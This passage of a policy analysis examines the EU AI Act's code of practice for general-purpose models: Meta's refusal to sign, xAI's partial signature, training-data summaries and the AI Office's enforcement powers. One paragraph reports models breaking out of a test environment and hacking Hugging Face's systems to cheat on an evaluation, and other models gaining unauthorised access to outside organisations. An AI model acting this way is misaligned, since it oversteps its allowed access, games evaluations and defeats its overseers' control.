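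A better reply to Meta is that Article 56 of the Act says codes of practice should cover the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks. The legislators therefore asked for detail that Article 55 lacks, such as safety frameworks, risk tiers and reports to the AI Office. Meta could make a stronger argument about outside evaluators, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not say that anyone independent must carry it out. The rule against crawling pirate websites is another addition. These arguably extend particular duties, but they fall well short of going "far beyond the scope" of the Act.

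The Commission had already made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) points out, but Meta refused all three. An objection to the copyright rules alone therefore cannot explain Meta's refusal.

Meta did sign a separate voluntary EU code in 2026, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission says that code had 266 signatories by mid-November. It covers a different duty, under Article 50 of the Act, and signing it does not affect Meta's position under Articles 53 and 55.

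Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is evidence against this, at least in the literal sense. However, refusing meant closer scrutiny from the Commission, which a company with several large models in Europe would have to take seriously.

### xAI's partial signature

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used the option that Meta turned down. It signed the safety and security chapter and left out the other two, accusing the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. The Commission's list states the consequence: xAI has to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright obligations by "alternative adequate means". It keeps the benefits of signing for Article 55 and loses them for Article 53.

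xAI accepted the safety chapter, which contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments and is the most expensive to follow. It refused the transparency and copyright chapters, which apply to every provider, however small. The charge of overreach is hard to apply to transparency, where the main task is to fill in the documentation form. On copyright, the charge has the same limited support as Google's complaint. Refusing either chapter saves xAI little work, because the duties in Article 53 still apply.

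xAI now also relies on its own methods for the separate duty to mark AI-generated content. It is not on the list of companies that signed the labelling code. IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes how the company, now called SpaceXAI, announced an invisible watermark for text from its Grok models, starting on 7 November 2026. The signal lies in the model's choice of words and word fragments, and a detector can pick it up. SpaceXAI named the AI Act as its reason and applied the watermark to its developer service worldwide, but a customer's administrator can switch it off for any model. The AI Office would have to decide whether a safeguard that customers can disable is adequate, and it would face the same kind of judgement over whatever xAI offers in place of the transparency and copyright chapters.

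### The list after a year

Kroet reported on 1 August 2025, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, that the first official list had 26 companies. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories and showed xAI separately. The Commission counted 21 on 1 August 2026 and listed the same 21 in September.

Eight firms left the Commission's list of signatories between April and August: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One firm, AI Studio Delta, joined. The list gives no reason for the departures. The firms left before 2 August, when the AI Office gained the power to impose fines, so they may have wanted to avoid being held to commitments they couldn't keep.

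It is at least as likely that they had no reason to be on the list. Signing gives a firm an easier way to prove that it meets its duties under Article 53, which is of no use to a firm that has none. In 2025 Commission insiders told TechInformed that a model would count as general-purpose if it was trained with at least about 10^23 computing operations, a hundredth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. That is far more than most small software companies ever use, and none of the eight is known for training large models. Such firms could easily join because the Commission had let "potential future" providers sign.

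The loss of a quarter of the list is therefore weak evidence about support for the Code. All the large developers that signed in 2025 are still on it. The number of names was never a good measure of the safety chapter's reach either, because a company without a systemic-risk model can choose whether to apply that chapter, and to which of its models.

Meta was still absent in September 2026 and xAI was still listed for one chapter. Neither appears to have changed its position since.

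### FLI on the signatories

FLI gave its clearest judgement on signing before anyone had signed, when Caroli and Uuk warned about companies that threatened to stay out. After that, its newsletter mostly reported news. The issues of 21 July and 5 August 2025, listed in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, open by announcing that the Commission had released the Code and that the rules now applied. Neither opening praises the companies that signed or criticises Meta.

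In the issue of 19 August, Uuk summarised a New York Times article by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, who took a sharper view. Bradford contrasted Meta, which accused the EU of overreach and sought the Trump administration's support, with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which saw a chance to win users' trust and to run one policy worldwide. Microsoft's statement supports her point about trust, and OpenAI's letter to California supports the one about a single policy. Google fits her account poorly, since it signed while warning that the Code might harm Europe's competitiveness.

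Uuk also summarised Soder and Prović, who expected the Code to give the AI Office its first view of how the most advanced developers manage risk. Prović worked at the AI Office, so this was partly a regulator's hope for its own Code. What the AI Office learns also depends on who signs. It receives safety reports under the Code from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, but has to rely on the Act alone for Meta and the Chinese developers.

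## How FLI's judgement has fared since the rules took effect

For a year after 2 August 2025, the AI Office could talk to providers of GPAI models about their new duties, but it could not fine them or compel them to hand over documents. Within six weeks of that date, FLI's newsletter reported a prominent dispute.

### GPT-5's missing summary

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties took effect. The extension to August 2027 covers only models that were already on the market, so OpenAI had to publish a summary of GPT-5's training content straight away, on the AI Office's template. Providers can give rough ranges for the amount of data, but they are also asked to name their web crawlers and the websites they scraped most.

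OpenAI instead put one sentence about training data in GPT-5's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, quotes that sentence in full. OpenAI's sentence lists public internet data, information from third-party partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers, but it names no websites and gives no quantities.

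Uuk made this the headline of his 15 September newsletter, "Concerns Around GPT-5 Compliance". In the opening, he relayed the concern but did not declare a breach. OpenAI's one possible defence was that a provider may not need a separate summary for a model built on an earlier one. If GPT-5 counted as an update of a model from before August 2025, OpenAI could have claimed the extension. But that would be hard to argue for a model the company had presented as a new generation.

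Google and Mistral did much the same when they released Gemini 3 and the Mistral 3 models later that year. Both had signed the Code, as had OpenAI. Open Future argued that by signing, the companies had acknowledged the duty to publish. It suggested that each was waiting for another to go first while nobody could be fined, and that none wanted to admit how similar their training data was.

In January 2026 the Commission was questioning whether the leading firms complied, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. In March an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Open-source developers were ahead of the large companies, according to *How Big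 AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published that month by Tech Policy Press.

OpenAI published its training-content summaries in the weeks before fines could begin. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model went on the EU market. The summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July, although AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026), an assessment by an AI accountability lab in Dublin, records a version from 26 June.

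Neither document settles the original complaint. OpenAI states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of an earlier model and that its summary covers GPT-5.2 and later releases, so the summary does not cover GPT-5. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list of summaries, does not list GPT-5's as either found or missing. OpenAI therefore seems never to have published a summary for GPT-5, and no penalty has become public. The concern in the newsletter was justified, but the dispute faded without a ruling.

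Overall, the number of summaries AIAL counted rose from 39 on 7 August 2026 to 80 by December, but the number of models it thought lacked one also rose, from 20 to 46. AIAL rates most of the large developers' summaries poorly, with a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ or C for usefulness, while small open developers such as the French company Pleias get top marks. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL complains that it found some documents almost by accident and that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Copyright holders need those names most, because without them they can't tell whether a company used their work.

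### Powers, fines and staff

The powers that began on 2 August 2026 build on one another. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) describes them in its summary of an article by Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School. Under Article 91 of the Act, the AI Office can demand the documents that providers must keep, and JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* adds that it can request any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access, for example through an API. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

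Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a worldwide annual turnover below €500 million, although press reports often put the maximum at 3 percent of turnover. The Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently breached its duties, ignored a request or answered it misleadingly, refused access to a model, or disobeyed an order under Article 93.

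The AI Office can also draw on outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for firms that build on a model to report its provider. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. The lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, supports the Office's work on testing models.

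Published figures for the Office's own staff range from about 35 to 145 because they count different groups. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) includes a breakdown from a Commission official. The lowest figures appear there and in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports Virkkunen's answer to the European Parliament.

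| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 145 | Commission official, in Soares | All AI Office staff, in six teams |
| 34 | The same official | The regulation and compliance team |
| 38 | The same official | The AI safety team |
| About 35 | Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, in Soares | People who work on enforcement |
| 36 | Stan | The unit that evaluates models |
| 40 of 140 | Virkkunen, in Agence Europe | Staff who work on AI safety |

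The compliance and safety teams together have 72 people, which is probably the fairest measure of the staff available to supervise providers. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to these two teams, their combined staff would grow by about half.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent GPAI providers requests headed "Simple request for information", according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, so he had dealt with the AI Office directly. He writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

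Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how they protect the physical infrastructure. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Code's safety chapter covers all these subjects except perhaps the handling of outside recommendations, so a signatory that had kept its commitments should have had most of the answers ready.

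More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the training-data form or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request, and risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A spokesman said the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received letters. The Commission confirmed separate contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but would not say whether either had received a formal request, according to *More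 than 30 AI companies were covered*, a Ukrainian news report.

The Commission's list had 21 full signatories at the time, plus xAI, so at least nine of the recipients had not signed the Code. That isn't evidence of harsher treatment for non-signatories, because most of the world's model developers have not signed. Virkkunen said some providers were left out because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them in recent months. Signatories are more likely to have had such a dialogue, since they have a forum with the AI Office, but a company could also have one without signing.

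### Uuk's essay and the pressure on the Commission

Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), published two weeks before enforcement began, answers critics who say that ChatGPT had made the Act obsolete before it passed. Uuk concedes that the Commission's 2021 proposal regulated the uses of AI and made no provision for models with thousands of uses. But FLI and others pointed out the gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The Slovenian presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate, raised the issue that November, and the French presidency pursued it in 2022. Parliament proposed rules for foundation models in June 2023 and agreed on the present duties with the Council that December.

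On this account, legislators adapted the law while they were writing it, and left the details to a Code that the AI Office can update without reopening the Act. The chronology supports the claim that legislators adapted the law. It reflects less well on the Commission, which heard the warning in 2021 and still needed two years and a political shock before the rules were settled. The Code's flexibility is untested, since nobody has revised it yet.

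Uuk writes that the Act's effectiveness will depend on implementation, institutional capacity and the political will to take difficult decisions, and that "the real test begins now". His essay also contains FLI's main comment on resources, which is mild. He says the AI Office has more than 125 staff and expects it to reach the roughly 140 the Commission planned in 2024, but he doesn't say whether 140 is enough. The official count, published ten days later, was 145, which suggests the office had already passed 140 when he wrote.

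That same week, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the evaluation. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, so his objection may be about timing. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, told Soares that Europe had responded with "silence".

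Other critics, including members of the European Parliament, faulted the rules themselves. The MEPs called them inadequate for models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed governments with its ability to find security flaws, as reported in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. A Commission official replied that the EU's rules were built to last and that the task was to implement them. The summer's incidents give that reply some support, because the Act already treats loss of control and cyberattacks as systemic risks and requires providers to report serious incidents. In July the Commission still lacked the power to compel answers, but it gained that power within two weeks.

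Before August, SaferAI and other groups wrote to the Commission asking it to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that a small staff should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. By that standard the start was mixed. The AI Office sent its requests within a month, but to dozens of companies at once, and it appears to have fined nobody by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so the lack of fines is not yet a sign of weakness. Accepting low-quality summaries into 2027 would be a more serious sign, because the summaries are public and easy to check.

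Pressure from Washington went in the opposite direction. After the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". He was not speaking about the AI Act, but the Commission enforces both laws and the companies that would face the largest AI fines are also American, so officials have to expect a similar reaction. American politicians disagree about the underlying issue, however. In the same month, US lawmakers proposed that developers should be able to shut down their models in an emergency, which is similar to measures the Commission can now order.

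### Three claims from July 2025

In the article they published on the day of the Code's release, Caroli and Uuk argued that the companies facing the strictest duties were already doing most of what the Code asks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of that claim. The researchers, at SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported every score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

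They also worked out a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median company | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Some of the lowest scores were for things the Code requires. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified risks, and none reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

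The percentages don't measure compliance with the Code, because the yardstick is stricter and the researchers judged what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI campaigns for firmer enforcement. Even so, a median of 18 percent is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies were already doing most of the work. The peer ceiling helps explain how Caroli and Uuk could have reached their view. Much of the best practice they credited to the industry existed at one company or another, but no company had adopted all of it.

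Caroli and Uuk were more accurate about transparency, where they had warned that the companies' frameworks were weak and blamed a lack of will. OpenAI's behaviour fits that explanation, since it was able to publish the summaries in the final weeks before it could be fined.

Their second claim, that dialogue would come before investigation, has held up well. According to the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office said in mid-2026 that technical dialogues with companies had been its main tool since the previous year, and that it would use formal powers where dialogue proved insufficient. Mätzler found its approach before August "very cooperative". The August requests followed the same order. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the form or had ignored informal questions, and even these requests come before any formal investigation. This was sound reassurance for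 companies worried about sudden fines, but months of dialogue produced few summaries from the largest developers until the fines were close.

The third claim was that a company that threatens not to sign "erodes trust with regulators". If that were true of Meta, the company should have had a harder time than the signatories, but there is no public sign of this. Meta's models were also involved in a hacking incident, but the Commission has not confirmed talks with Meta like those it held with OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed.

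Meta's record on training data looks no worse than that of Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. AIAL has found training-data summaries for three of Meta's Muse models, with the same grades as most of Anthropic's, and lists no Meta model as missing one. It lists 14 Google models, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI as missing summaries, though these companies also release more models. It lists none from xAI, which rejected the Code's transparency and copyright chapters.

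Trust is hard to observe from outside, and the Commission keeps its requests confidential. Meta may be facing the closer scrutiny that the Commission said companies outside the Code should expect. But Virkkunen said that whether a company was sent a request depended on whether it had published its form, answered questions and kept up a dialogue, all of which a company can do without signing.
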